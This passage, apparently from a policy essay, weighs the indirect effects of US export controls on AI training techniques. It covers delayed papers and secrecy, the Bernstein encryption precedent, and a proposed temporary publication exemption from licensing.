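The reply therefore seems right about the direct effect of a narrow control, but the indirect effects are harder to dismiss. The company that reviewed its optimiser before publishing it would have to decide, for every promising technique, whether BIS had listed it and which foreign staff could work on it in the meantime. Some papers would come out late, and some managers would keep techniques secret to avoid having to consult a lawyer. Officials could also misstate the rules, as they did when they told Bernstein that the encryption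 rules covered his academic paper. They corrected themselves only after he sued.

The control might also lead companies to publish a few techniques. If a company can't sell a technique to China but can publish it freely, publishing becomes relatively more attractive. Universities would benefit from this, but it would make the control less effective.

The supporters' reply also suggests that a licence requirement would have limited benefit. If companies guard their best methods so closely that they hardly ever sell them to Chinese laboratories, requiring a licence for such sales would do little harm to research because there would be few sales to stop. The benefit would depend on rarer cases, such as a struggling start-up with one good secret, a joint venture or a paid consultant.

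BIS could limit the damage to research by treating a new technique, perhaps for up to six months, as intended for publication until the company decides otherwise. The foreign researchers who helped invent it could then keep working on it, and a paper would not have to wait for a licence. A company could abuse this exemption by putting off the decision while it explained the technique to a Chinese partner, so the exemption would have to cover the company's own staff and ordinary scientific exchange, but not a paid transfer to someone else.
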